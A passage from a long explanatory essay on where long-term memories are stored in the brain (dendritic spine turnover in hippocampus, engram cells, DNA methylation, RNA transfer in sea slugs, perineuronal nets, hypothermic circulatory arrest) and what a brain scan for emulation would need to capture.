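The hippocampus is harder to study because it lies more than a millimetre below the surface of the mouse brain and its spines are about ten times as dense as those in many parts of the cortex. For *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus* (2015), Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer implanted a glass tube just above CA1, one of the main regions of the hippocampus, and lowered a tiny lens into the tube. In four mice imaged every three days for three weeks, 46% of the spines appeared in every session.

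That figure made the spines look more stable than they were, because the microscope could not separate spines less than about 0.6 micrometres apart. Attardo and colleagues checked some dendrites in brain slices with a much sharper method called STED, which uses a second laser to narrow the glowing spot. Of the spines that had looked single, 23% turned out to be two and 6% to be three. If two merged spines each have an independent 60% chance of surviving four days, the chance that both disappear is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the pair looks like a single spine with an 84% chance of survival.

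New spines can also grow where old ones were and be mistaken for them. Attardo and colleagues built a mathematical model that included both effects and used it to compare many possible mixtures of permanent and temporary spines with their data. The best fit had no permanent spines and a mean lifetime of about 10 days, which would leave 5% of the original spines after a month. The team could not rule out some mixtures with permanent spines, though these fitted less well. The same analysis of the 28-day data from the cortex confirmed that about 60% of those spines were long-lasting, so the model alone does not explain the difference between the two regions.

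In *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018) avoided most of the merging by using STED in living mice. Their microscope could resolve details as small as 54 nanometres, compared with 325 in its ordinary mode. On 14 dendrites in three mice, they found that 60.8% of spines survived four days, compared with 74.9% when measured in the ordinary mode. The sharper images showed more turnover, as Attardo and colleagues had predicted.

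Optical errors can also make turnover look higher than it is. A spine that tilts towards or away from the microscope may be hidden by the dendrite's glow and counted as lost. Attardo and colleagues tested this by tilting brain slices by 5 and 10 degrees, which was at least about as much as the dendrites tilted between sessions. They could still identify over 95% of the spines, so tilting cannot explain most of the turnover.

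Laboratories still disagree about how long hippocampal spines last, however. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which about 96% of them survived for 16 days. That experiment examined a different layer of CA1, with partly different inputs, and used ordinary two-photon images without correcting for merged spines. Nobody knows how much of the difference in results is due to the layer and how much to the method.

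### Effects of anaesthesia and surgery

Most of these mice were imaged under anaesthesia, which can itself alter spines. In *Anesthetics fragment hippocampal network activity, alter spine dynamics, and affect memory consolidation*, Yang, Chini and colleagues (2021) imaged the same CA1 dendrites in mice that were awake or under one of three anaesthetics, leaving 30 days between conditions. Their measure of turnover, which counts both new and lost spines, was about 19 to 20% per four days in awake mice. It rose to 24 to 25% with isoflurane and fell to 13 to 16% with a mixture of ketamine and xylazine.

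Attardo and colleagues used isoflurane, which is unlikely to have caused the short lifetimes they found, because in the comparison it raised turnover by adding new spines and did not change how many old ones survived. Pfeiffer and colleagues used ketamine and xylazine, which made spines more stable, so the true loss in their mice may have been greater than 40%.

An effect of surgery on turnover is harder to rule out. To reach the hippocampus, surgeons often remove part of the cortex above it. Attardo and colleagues found only a thin layer of reactive cells next to the glass implant, and spine density was about the same as on the side without one. But density would also stay the same if an injury made spines appear and disappear at equally higher rates. Comparing turnover with and without surgery would be more informative, but an ordinary microscope cannot image spines that deep without surgery.

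### Why an average rate is not enough

If 40% of spines disappear every four days and every spine runs the same risk, about 2% remain after 30 days (0.6^(30/4)). If instead half the spines are permanent and the other half account for all the loss, the temporary half must lose 80% of its members every four days. Almost none of the temporary spines remain after a month, but all the permanent ones do, so about half of all the spines survive.

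| Days | Left if all spines run the same risk | Left if half are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 36% | 52% |
| 16 | 13% | 50% |
| 30 | 2% | 50% |

The two cases leave the same share of spines after four days but very different shares after thirty, so a high average rate of loss is compatible with a stable core of synapses that could hold memories. Pfeiffer and colleagues also counted spines after two days, when 78.1% remained. Given that figure, 61% would remain on the fourth day if all spines were equally likely to disappear, and 66% would remain if half were permanent. The measured value was 60.8%, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, which favours equal likelihood only slightly.

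Other evidence suggests that some spines are more likely to disappear than others. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that about half of the spines present in all three sessions had large heads and narrow necks, compared with 7% of the shorter-lived ones. Klimmt, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, followed 3,418 CA1 spines over 13 days. Over a 12-day window, spines already present at the start lasted an average of 2.7 days longer than new ones. If all spines had the same constant risk of disappearing, their age would make no difference. Merged spines may account for part of this gap, because they look old and stable.

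In the same data, a spine's size only weakly predicted how long it survived. Over the 12 days, a spine larger than three-quarters of the others lasted only about two-thirds of a day longer than one in the smallest quarter. Hippocampal spines therefore seem to vary in how long they last, but this is not yet evidence that some of them are permanent.

### Responses at single synapses

A spine can also stay in place while the signal through it changes. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (Rais and Wiegert, 2026) measured both spine survival and signalling in awake mice. CA1 neurons receive much of their input from CA3, a neighbouring region. The researchers made CA3 neurons on one side of the brain sensitive to red light, delivered through an optic fibre. On the other side, a few CA1 neurons made a protein that glows when calcium enters, which happens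 in a spine when its synapse is active enough.

The mice stood on a treadmill with their heads held still, and the light flashed only when they were not moving. Rais and Wiegert first used strong flashes to find CA1 neurons that received plenty of input from the stimulated cells. About two weeks later they began imaging, in five sessions four days apart, using flashes too weak to make the CA1 neurons fire in most trials. They averaged up to 40 trials per session to decide whether each spine had responded. They followed 929 spines on 17 dendrites in five mice for 16 days.

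Only 175 of the spines, or 19%, ever responded. Of those, about 82% responded in one session, 12.0% in two, 4.6% in three and 1.1% in four. Although different spines responded on different days, the number that responded in each session did not change detectably over the 16 days, and neither did the average response of a whole dendrite.

The spines also appeared and disappeared. Of all the spines seen, 19.7% were present in every session and 45.6% were present only temporarily. At most 53% of the spines present on the first day lasted throughout. The responsive spines were larger on average and survived longer than the rest. Mice that received no light stimulation had similar turnover, so the stimulation probably did not cause it.

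A silent spine may still be connected, so the experiment cannot show that most hippocampal synapses switch on and off every few days. The spine's synapse may be too weak to let in a detectable amount of calcium, or its input may come from a CA3 neuron that the light did not reach, since roughly half of the input comes from the other side of the brain. Transmitter release also often fails at these synapses, so a spine whose response is near the detection limit could seem to switch on and off without any lasting change in strength.

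Some of the single-session responses may also have been false positives, because random noise would rarely produce a response in the same spine twice. They can't all have been noise, because the responsive spines were larger and longer-lived than the others. But a given spine's volume did not differ significantly between sessions when it responded and sessions when it didn't, which fits the idea that much of the variation was in that day's signal rather than in the synapse's lasting structure.

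The stability of the dendrite also needs to be interpreted cautiously. The light activated many CA3 neurons together, so the experiment measured how strongly a dendrite responded to them as a group. A memory may depend on which neurons in the group are connected to the dendrite. If a dendrite lost its inputs from some neurons and gained equally strong inputs from others, its total response would stay the same, but the information in its connections would change. Rais and Wiegert did not test a memory, and they leave tracking the synapses tied to a particular behaviour to future work.

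### Changes in size

Persistent spines still grow and shrink, even when the animal is not learning anything in particular. In the auditory cortex, according to Lamprecht, spines that persisted for months changed in proportion to their size. A 20% change therefore adds or removes five times as much volume in a spine that is five times as large. Repeated proportional changes tend to produce many small spines and a few very large ones, as researchers find in the cortex.

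Such changes can add up. If a spine's volume rose or fell at random by 10% each day, with no tendency to return to its original size, it would typically be larger or smaller by a factor of about 1.7 after a month. Real spines may drift less. Klimmt and colleagues ranked the spines of each CA1 neuron by size and found that the order was moderately consistent over 13 days. In the visual-cortex experiment, the average size and receptor content of persistent spines were stable, although averages can hide changes in individual spines that cancel out.

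Researchers cannot tell from imaging alone whether a spine changed at random or because of learning they did not notice. If most of the changes are random, a spine's exact size on a given day is partly noise, which limits the precision a scan would need.

### Memories whose neurons change

Neural activity changes over time too. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. Over days, different cells come to fire at the same location, even though the surroundings haven't changed. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Attardo and colleagues note that the set of place cells in CA1 turns over in about a month, roughly as fast as the spines do, and suggest that changing inputs could be the cause.

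Drift can start without the loss of synapses. In the computer model of *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, neurons slowly become more or less easy to excite. When a memory is reactivated, the cells that happen to be excitable at the time also fire, and their connections to the other active cells grow stronger. Drift can also be very fast. *Flexibility of functional neuronal assemblies supports human memory* reports that the make-up of groups of human neurons drifted by 21% within about half an hour, while memory remained intact. At that speed, changes in firing are a more likely cause than spine replacement.

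In a standard model, a memory is an assembly, a group of strongly interconnected neurons that tend to fire together. Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Drifting Assemblies for Persistent Memory* that an assembly can replace all its neurons and still hold the same memory, if the change is gradual.

Suppose a certain smell activates an assembly of 100 neurons, which triggers an avoidance response. One day, three neurons lose their connections to the group and three others join by chance. The new neurons fire together with the 97 remaining members, so learning rules such as Hebb's strengthen their links with the group. The same rules connect them to the neurons that signal the smell and to those that produce the response. When the next three members leave, the neurons that joined earlier can help train the replacements. If three neurons were replaced each day, only about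 1% of the original neurons would remain after 150 days, but the smell would still trigger avoidance. If all 100 were replaced at once, none would be left to train the new ones.

The idea resembles Crick's proposal for proteins, with neurons in place of molecules. It also needs the right balance between change and repair. *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* describes two simulated networks that differed only in how much each pairing of spikes changed a synapse. The assemblies kept the same neurons when these changes were small, but eventually replaced all of them when the changes were larger. The same basic mechanism can therefore produce either stable or drifting assemblies, and only measurements can show which occur in a real brain.

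The neurons that read out a memory must adjust to the drift. Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary, neuroscientists at Cambridge, propose that neurons can detect when some of their inputs change and modify their connections to compensate, according to Neuroscience News' *How Changes in the Neural Code Unlock the Brain's Inner Learning*. Drift might also be useful, because in the model of *Stability through plasticity* it moves memories into sparser, more robust patterns of activity. But the version of the model that fully protects old memories from new learning works only in a simple network that stores fewer memories than it has input neurons.

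### A stable core or a stable pattern?

The best evidence for a stable core comes from the cortex, where some lasting spines are linked to learning. Lamprecht describes experiments in which mice that learned to balance on a rotating rod grew new spines, and the mice that kept more of these spines performed better a week later. In another experiment, researchers put a light-sensitive protein into spines that had formed or enlarged during motor training. When they used light to shrink those spines a day later, the mice lost the skill. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation, but the memory was only a day old.

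*Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed spines in the frontal cortex as mice learned to fear a tone. Its statistical analysis suggests that activity during learning protected a spine from elimination and made the loss of its neighbours more likely. The brain might select a core of synapses to keep in this way, but the team inferred the effect from observations over a few days and did not protect or remove any spines.

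On this view, rapid turnover in the hippocampus does not erase old memories. Stanford News reports that damage to a mouse's hippocampus erases memories less than about a month old but spares older ones, which by then depend on the cortex. Hippocampal spines would then last about as long as they need to hold a memory.

The match is only rough. The memory that Hsieh and colleagues erased with ζ-stat was four weeks old and still depended on the hippocampus. If CA1 spines last 10 days on average, only about 6% of those present during learning should have remained by then. Perhaps the memory relied on a minority of synapses that last unusually long, or on synapses elsewhere in the hippocampus. Or perhaps new synapses had taken over from the old ones, as the drifting model predicts.

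The case for a stable pattern is that behaviour stays steady even though synapses turn over rapidly and neural activity changes. But nobody has watched a single memory survive the replacement of its synapses. Switching on the neurons that were active during learning can still trigger recall weeks later, which is evidence against complete replacement, although The Transmitter points out that those neurons might merely prompt recall from cells elsewhere. None of the eight scientists it consulted accepted either extreme, and most thought that memories are stored across synapses, cells and circuits together. A mixture seems most plausible at present, with a durable core in the cortex and more turnover in the hippocampus, but the proportions are unknown.

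A complete scan of a brain at one moment could capture the memory in either case. If there is a stable core of synapses, the scan would record it along with many synapses that were about to disappear. The emulation could include them all without anyone having to tell them apart, and errors in copying small, short-lived spines might do little harm.

If the memory is a drifting pattern, it is still present in the connections that exist when the brain is scanned, but recent and short-lived synapses may carry part of it. Leaving out small spines would then be riskier. The scan and any recordings of brain activity would also have to come from the same time, because a recording made years earlier of which neurons a person used to recall a childhood home might no longer match the wiring.

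The difference matters more once the emulation runs. Freezing its synapses keeps the memory as the scan recorded it, but if they can change, the emulation needs rules for updating them. These rules must protect the core of a memory that has a stable one, while a drifting memory needs rules that also train each new member of the assembly and keep the assembly's inputs and outputs aligned with it as it changes. If synapses turn over without accurate rules, an emulation could lose its memories within months, even if it started from a perfect scan.

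## Could long-term memory be stored somewhere other than synapses?

The mechanisms described so far place memory at synapses, either in their strength or in the pattern of connections they form. Many experiments support this view but none has proved it, and critics have proposed several other places where memory could be stored. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) sets out both sides. Where memory is stored matters for emulation because a scan that recorded every synapse perfectly would still miss a memory stored in a neuron's DNA.

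### Finding the neurons that take part in a memory

Neurons briefly switch on certain genes, such as Fos, after strong activity, and researchers use this to tag the cells that are active during learning. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* (2016) describes mice with an artificial gene circuit that makes a light-sensitive channel whenever Fos switches on, unless the drug doxycycline is present. Researchers withdraw the drug shortly before giving the mice foot shocks in a particular box, so only neurons active around that time make the channel. Later, in a different box that the mice have no reason to fear, shining light into the hippocampus makes them freeze, as frightened mice do.

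Silencing tagged cells instead weakens the fear response, according to experiments listed in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026). Mice, like people, forget much of what they learn in infancy, but light can bring back a memory lost this way. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), mice received shocks in a box at 17 days old. At 63 days, light on the tagged cells made them freeze. The light did not make mice freeze if they had visited the box in infancy without receiving shocks.

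Natural recall may come to depend on different cells over time. *The mysteries of remote memory* (Albo and Gräff, 2018) reviews an experiment in which recall soon after training reactivated tagged cells in the hippocampus, amygdala and cortex. After two weeks, the original pattern of activity persisted only in the cortex, which fits the earlier evidence from hippocampal damage.

None of this identifies the storage medium, because light makes the whole neuron fire, whether learning changed its synapses, ion channels or DNA. Most tagging methods also mark the entire cell, as *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* (2026) points out, so they reveal little about which of its synapses changed. The light may also act partly through untagged neurons nearby, since it alters their excitability too, according to *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026).

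### Changing a memory by changing its synapses

Experiments that alter particular synapses test the question more directly. In one that Abraham and colleagues describe, researchers used light to stimulate the pathway that carries sound signals to the amygdala, and paired the stimulation with foot shocks. The animals came to fear the stimulation. A pattern of light pulses that weakens synapses then removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthens them restored it.

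The restoration has two possible explanations. The fear memory may have been stored in the strength of those synapses, so changing their strength changed the memory. Or the essential change may have been elsewhere in the brain, where the weakened pathway could no longer reach it. Abraham and colleagues accept that this experiment cannot exclude the second explanation.

In a later experiment, researchers gave animals two memories that shared some neurons in the amygdala. Strengthening or weakening the synapses belonging to one memory changed only that memory. A property of the whole cell cannot explain a difference between two memories that share the cell. This experiment and the motor-cortex one, in which shrinking recently enlarged spines removed a skill, are the best evidence that synapses hold information that the rest of the neuron does not.

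If a memory consists of certain synaptic changes, then making the same changes in an untrained animal should give it the memory. This prediction is still largely untested, and Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence that anyone can create a memory this way. The closest attempt was the restored fear in the amygdala, but those animals had already learned the fear once. An emulation would be the same test on a much larger scale, because it would install a brain's synaptic strengths in a system that never had the experiences that produced them.

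### Which neurons connect, or how strongly?

Synapses could store a memory in the pattern of which neurons connect, with the strength of each connection mattering only for recall. The main evidence is a 2015 experiment from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT, which team members describe in Poo and colleagues. The team tagged neurons in mice while training them to fear a box, then injected a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which neurons need to sustain LTP for more than a few hours. The treated mice later showed little fear of the box, and their tagged cells lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines seen in untreated mice. Yet when the team activated the tagged cells with light, the treated mice froze about as much as the untreated ones.

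After learning, tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, an early stage of the pathway through the hippocampus, were more likely to connect to tagged neurons than to untagged ones in the next stage, CA3. This pattern survived the drug. The team concluded that the pattern of connections holds the information, while synaptic strength governs how easily ordinary cues can retrieve it. To check that the light was not just triggering an inborn fear circuit, they silenced CA1 during training. Later stimulation of the dentate gyrus then produced no recall, so the circuit had to be active during learning.

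Abraham and colleagues object that nobody knows how completely the drug blocked protein production, or whether strengthened synapses survived elsewhere in the circuit. Light also makes many tagged cells fire at once, which could push a signal through connections too weak for natural recall. A newer difficulty is that a drug of the same kind prevents new synapses from forming between engram cells, according to *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science* (2026). If so, the surviving pattern of connections cannot consist of new synapses formed during learning.

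Tonegawa's team had suggested a way around this. Some synapses are "silent", meaning they have NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors. Learning could switch such a synapse on by adding AMPA receptors, perhaps without the cell making new protein. If so, a scan would need more than a map of contacts, because a silent synapse and a weak working one might look much alike under an electron microscope.

Researchers have since looked directly at the wiring of engram cells, with conflicting results. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used an enzyme visible in electron microscope images to tag neurons that were active during fear training. A week after training, they reconstructed blocks of CA1 that each contained about 200,000 synapses. Tagged CA3 neurons were not much more likely to connect to tagged CA1 neurons than to untagged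 ones, and tagged cells had the same numbers of spines and terminals as their neighbours. However, the axons of tagged cells had more terminals that each contacted several dendrites, whether or not the receiving neurons had also been active during training.

*GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* (2026) summarises imaging of the same pathway in living mice, which gave a different result. CA1 neurons that joined the engram already had more connections than other neurons to the CA3 cells that would join it, and learning added new synapses between the two groups. The methods differ in what they label and when the measurements are made, which may explain part of the conflict. The imaging also raises a problem for Tonegawa's account. If engram cells were well connected before training, their preferential connections are partly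 a reason they were active together, rather than a record of what the mouse learned. *Early changes in the properties of CA3 engram cells* (2025) reports that tagged CA3 cells received more excitatory input within hours of learning, but that the experiment could not establish whether the extra input was there before learning.

### Changes in a neuron's excitability

A neuron can also change its excitability, or how readily it fires in response to a given input, by altering the number or behaviour of its ion channels. Excitability affects which neurons join an engram. In the lateral amygdala, fear learning recruits 10 to 30% of neurons, favouring the more excitable ones, according to *Fear learning induces synaptic potentiation between engram neurons* (2024). *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* (Khalaf and Gräff, 2016) reviews experiments in which researchers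 gave some amygdala neurons extra CREB, a protein that controls other genes and makes cells more excitable. These neurons were three times as likely as their neighbours to show the activity of engram cells. Killing them after training impaired the memory. Silencing them temporarily also blocked recall, but the memory was back the next day.

A neuron may be excitable during learning without storing the memory by staying excitable. Uytiepo and colleagues recorded from CA1 neurons a week after training and found that tagged cells were harder to excite than untagged ones. They tested only eight neurons of each kind, but the result does not fit the simple idea that a memory persists as raised excitability.

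The best evidence for storage inside a neuron comes from Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellar cortex. Researchers repeatedly stimulated two inputs to such a cell, a fixed interval apart. The cell began to fire less in response to the first input, with a timing that reflected the trained interval. The researchers concluded that neither excitatory nor inhibitory networks in the cerebellum could account for the timing, so it had to come from a mechanism within the cell. Abraham and colleagues count this among the main findings for storage inside neurons.

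Synapses, however, outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one. If each neuron had a single level of excitability, as finely graded as the strength of a synapse, excitability could store only about a thousandth as much as synapses. Excitability could also vary separately along different dendrites, which would raise its capacity. But a single level per neuron could not explain how two memories in the same amygdala neurons change independently. Langille and Brown (2018) argue in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* that memory needs both synaptic changes and changes within the cell.

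### Marks on DNA

Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, often to keep a gene switched off. Crick suggested in 1984 that such tags might preserve memories, and the biologist Robin Holliday developed the idea in 1999. The tags could last a long time because DNA has two strands, and a repair almost always replaces a stretch of only one. An enzyme can then copy the methyl groups from the old strand to the new one. Crick's pair of proteins works on the same principle, but biologists know that the copying mechanism for DNA exists.

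The key experiment, recounted by Khalaf and Gräff, used rats that had learned to fear a box. After the training, a gene for calcineurin, an enzyme that works against synaptic strengthening, gained methyl groups in the cortex and kept them for at least 30 days. The researchers infused drugs that block methylation into the anterior cingulate cortex, a region important for old memories. The drugs reduced the gene's methylation and disrupted the memory when given 30 days after training, but when given one day after training, they had no effect on the memory a month later. So the old memory depended on methylation that the cortex was still maintaining. Abraham and colleagues cite a similar finding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, where the same kind of drug disrupted a well-established memory.

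A memory can depend on methylation without being stored in it, though. Too much calcineurin in a neuron might weaken the synapses that hold the memory, in which case methylation would only be protecting those synapses. The drugs also act on many genes at once. As of 2016, according to Khalaf and Gräff, nobody had shown that the marks appear specifically in engram cells.

Histones can carry chemical marks too. Researchers have improved or impaired memory by changing these marks, but Holliday expected the marks to be less stable than methyl groups on DNA because they are not part of the DNA. In Poo and colleagues, Andrii Rudenko and Li-Huei Tsai suggest that such marks prepare an engram cell to respond quickly the next time it is active. Proteins made during recall would then strengthen the appropriate synapses. This would explain how a memory could survive the loss of synaptic strengthening,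 as in Tonegawa's experiment, but the synapses would still have to direct the response.

The most serious objection is that a neuron has one nucleus but thousands of synapses, and learning changes only some of them. In an experiment with *Aplysia* cells, researchers grew one sensory neuron so that it connected to two motor neurons. They applied five pulses of serotonin, the messenger that strengthens these synapses, to just one of the connections. Only that connection grew stronger for the long term, though both relied on the same nucleus. When the researchers also gave the other connection a single pulse, too little to produce a lasting change by itself, both grew stronger.

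The usual explanation is that the nucleus supplies materials to the whole cell, and a local tag determines which synapses use them. In another *Aplysia* experiment, newly made genetic messages travelled throughout the neuron, but only the stimulated synapses turned them into protein. If the nucleus stored the memory, it would therefore need some way to record which synapses are involved. Abraham and colleagues describe the idea that the nucleus holds the entire memory, but say that no one has explained how it would do this.

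### RNA transfer between sea slugs

One surprising challenge to the synaptic view comes from experiments with RNA, the molecule that carries genetic messages and helps regulate genes. Aplysia pull in their siphon, a breathing tube, when something touches it. After repeated electric shocks to the tail, they keep it in for much longer, a change called sensitization. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained animals this way for two days. The trained animals then kept the siphon in for 56 seconds on average, compared with about one second for untrained animals. The team extracted RNA from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into animals that had received no shocks.

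A day later, seven animals given RNA from trained donors withdrew the siphon for an average of 38.0 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for seven given RNA from untrained donors. The effect depended on DNA methylation. Among animals given RNA from trained donors, the seven also given a drug that blocks methylation withdrew the siphon for an average of 1.4 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds for the three given a drug-free injection instead.

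In culture, RNA from trained donors made sensory neurons fire 57% more spikes in response to a given current but did not change motor neurons. Training has the same pattern of effects in the living animal. The effect on synapses was much less clear. The average connection between sensory and motor neurons did not strengthen significantly, although 5 of the 32 treated connections strengthened by more than 150% and no control connection did.

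In the 1960s several groups reported that they had transferred memories between flatworms or between rats, but other laboratories repeatedly failed to reproduce the effect, and the field collapsed. Bédécarrats and colleagues had the advantage of an animal whose reflex biologists understand well, and the cellular changes support their behavioural result. But their groups of animals were small, they did not identify the active RNA, and they could not explain how it escaped the enzymes that normally destroy RNA outside cells. RNA might travel between neurons inside virus-like shells formed by the protein Arc, which carry RNA from one cell to another in mice and flies.

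Abraham and colleagues, including David Glanzman, who leads the slug laboratory, call the transfer result "difficult—perhaps impossible—to reconcile" with the synaptic hypothesis. That seems too strong for memory in general, because sensitization is a general increase in a reflex and involves no association between particular events. *Aplysia* has only about 20,000 neurons (Carney 2018, *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*), and an RNA that made one class of them more excitable could produce much of the behaviour without specifying any connection. To transfer the memory of a face or a route, an RNA would have to change different synapses in different ways, in a brain wired differently from the donor's. Abraham and colleagues suggest that changes to whole cells may work well for simple reflexes, while complex learning needs local changes.

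Glanzman's experiments on revived memories also suggest that some trace of a memory can survive the loss of at least the visible synaptic changes. In one experiment, blocking the restabilisation of a sensitization memory after its reactivation removed both the behaviour and the synaptic growth that came with it. A short course of training, too weak to produce a lasting memory in untrained animals, then brought the memory back. The experiment does not identify the trace that remained.

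### Nets around neurons

The chemist Roger Tsien proposed a candidate that, unlike those discussed so far, lies outside neurons. A mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net surrounds some neurons, with holes where synapses make contact. Tsien suggested that the pattern of holes records very old memories, with larger holes for stronger synapses. During learning, enzymes would cut new holes or widen existing ones.

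Lev-Ram, Lemieux and colleagues (2024), in *Do Perineuronal Nets Stabilize the Engram of a Synaptic Circuit?*, tested whether perineuronal nets last long enough to support long-term memory. They raised mice whose proteins contained a heavy form of nitrogen and switched them to ordinary nitrogen at 45 days old. Six months later, several net proteins still had 5 to 28% of the heavy label. After 18 months they had 2 to 7%, similar to the most durable proteins known in the brain. CaMKII and the other synaptic proteins tested had already dropped below the threshold for long-lived proteins by six months.

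Even so, the net proteins do not last for decades. If the loss ran at a constant rate, the most durable of them would have

half-life = 18 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.07) ≈ 4.7 months

share left after ten years = 0.07^(120/18) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

The molecules in human nets may last longer than those in mice, but even with a half-life of one year, only 0.1% of them would remain after ten years. A net could therefore store a childhood memory only if new molecules preserved the old pattern of holes, so the proposal reduces the problem of turnover but doesn't solve it.

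Lev-Ram and colleagues also gave mice a drug that blocks the net-cutting enzymes around the time of fear training. The mice remembered normally after 24 hours but showed much less fear than untreated mice after four weeks. Mice that lacked one of the enzymes from birth also had weaker memory at four weeks. The enzymes therefore matter for long-lasting memory, but the drug blocks several of them, and they may have effects besides shaping the nets. In other experiments, dissolving the nets with an enzyme caused memory loss. This is more direct evidence that the nets matter for memory, but the same loss would be expected if the nets only protect the synapses.

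The nets mainly surround fast-firing inhibitory neurons. Most pyramidal neurons in the hippocampus, including many that take part in fear memories, have none. Where nets exist, they fit closely around the synapses. In one reconstructed dendrite, either the net or an incoming terminal covered more than 98% of the surface. A good map of synapses might therefore contain most of the information in the nets' holes, unless a hole remains after its synapse shrinks or disappears.

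### Memory after metamorphosis and regrowth

If memory lies in synapses, destroying enough of them should destroy it. Patrick Trettenbrein, a critic of the synaptic theory, argued that some memories survive such destruction. Some insects apparently remember what they learned as larvae even after metamorphosis has rebuilt much of their brain. Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a severed head, have shown signs of retaining earlier memories after growing a new brain.

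Langille and Brown reply that a memory is spread over many synapses in many places, so losing some of them may weaken it without erasing it. They add that marks on DNA, or the self-sustaining activity of PKMζ, could help the remaining cells restore what was lost.

This is a reasonable explanation for memories that last through metamorphosis, because some larval neurons survive into the adult brain. These neurons and their surviving connections might carry enough of a simple memory, such as an aversion to a smell. The explanation works less well for planarians that lose the whole brain, because a memory stored there would be lost too, however widely it was spread. Something in the rest of the body would have to preserve the memory and influence the new brain as it grows. That could be a chemical mark, but it could also be the nerve cords that run along the worm's body, which have their own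 synapses. The planarian evidence also needs more caution than the insect evidence, because some attempts to replicate earlier flatworm research failed. Neither set of findings shows that a mammal could keep a detailed memory of an event through comparable destruction.

### What would have to be read

Several of these candidates may be necessary for memory without holding information that the synapses lack. If methylation or nets merely help synapses last, an emulation could reproduce their effect with general rules, and a scan would not have to record them for each cell. But a scan without them would lose part of the memory if they store differences that the synapses do not show. Nobody has yet ruled out that possibility, although the experiments on overlapping memories make it unlikely that any property of whole neurons stores most of the information in a memory.

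| Candidate | Strength of the evidence | What a reader would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of synapses | Strong: altering particular synapses changes particular memories. Few attempts to create a memory this way. | The size of each synapse and the number of working receptors in it |
| Pattern of connections | Moderate: light can trigger recall after a drug prevents lasting strengthening. Later wiring studies conflict. | Which neurons connect, and which of those synapses are silent |
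| Excitability of neurons | Strong for selecting engram cells, weak for long-term storage in mammals | The types, numbers and positions of ion channels in each neuron |
| Marks on DNA and histones | Moderate for maintaining memories, weak for storing their content | Methyl groups at particular DNA sites, and histone marks, in each neuron |
| RNA | Weak: one small transfer experiment on a simple reflex, after a history of failed replications | The identity and amount of the relevant RNA in each neuron |
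| Perineuronal nets | Moderate for protecting memories, weak for storing their content | The position and size of the holes around each synapse |

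## Does a brain whose activity has stopped still contain its memories?

A scan of a preserved brain shows where everything was at one moment, but not spikes, voltages or chemical reactions in progress. If a long-term memory consisted of continuous activity, such as a loop of neurons that keep one another firing, the scan would miss it however sharp the images were. One way to test this is to stop a brain's activity, restart it and check whether the memories remain.

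### Surgery on a silent brain

Surgeons do something close to this when they repair the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they cool the patient to roughly 14 to 20°C and stop the circulation while they work. A cold brain needs so little oxygen that it can survive for a while without blood flow.

Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, monitored 109 such patients with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the combined voltages of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. At an average of 24.4°C, the normal waves had given way to bursts separated by flat stretches. At an average of 17.8°C, the trace went flat. Patients varied widely, and only 60% had a flat trace by the time they reached 18°C or had cooled for 30 minutes. The trace was reliably flat only below 12.5°C or after more than 50 minutes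 of cooling. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* gives a range of 7.2 to 23.1°C for the temperature at which the trace goes flat.

In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues asked 29 patients with intellectually demanding jobs, and someone who knew each patient well, usually a spouse, whether the operation had changed the patient. The patients had gone without circulation for 17 to 54 minutes. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", they rated themselves 3.01 on average, and the people who knew them rated them 3.00. The scores of 21 similar patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest were nearly the same. The average for memory alone was also close to 3.

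The questionnaire was a weak test for subtle harm, because it relied on impressions and 16 of the 45 patients who received it did not reply, some of whom may have done badly. But a spouse would notice if someone had forgotten their profession or their wedding, and we would expect losses like these if long-term memories were a form of ongoing activity.

Formal tests have given less uniform results. In *Circulatory arrest versus cerebral perfusion during pulmonary endarterectomy surgery (PEACOG)*, Vuylsteke, Sharples and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 74 patients to surgery in which either their circulation was stopped for up to 20 minutes at a time at 20°C or blood kept flowing to the brain. Twelve weeks later, the groups did not differ significantly on tests of attention, word learning and dexterity, and both had improved. However, some of these brains were probably still electrically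 active at 20°C, and the word test measured how well patients learned a new list, not whether they kept memories from before surgery.

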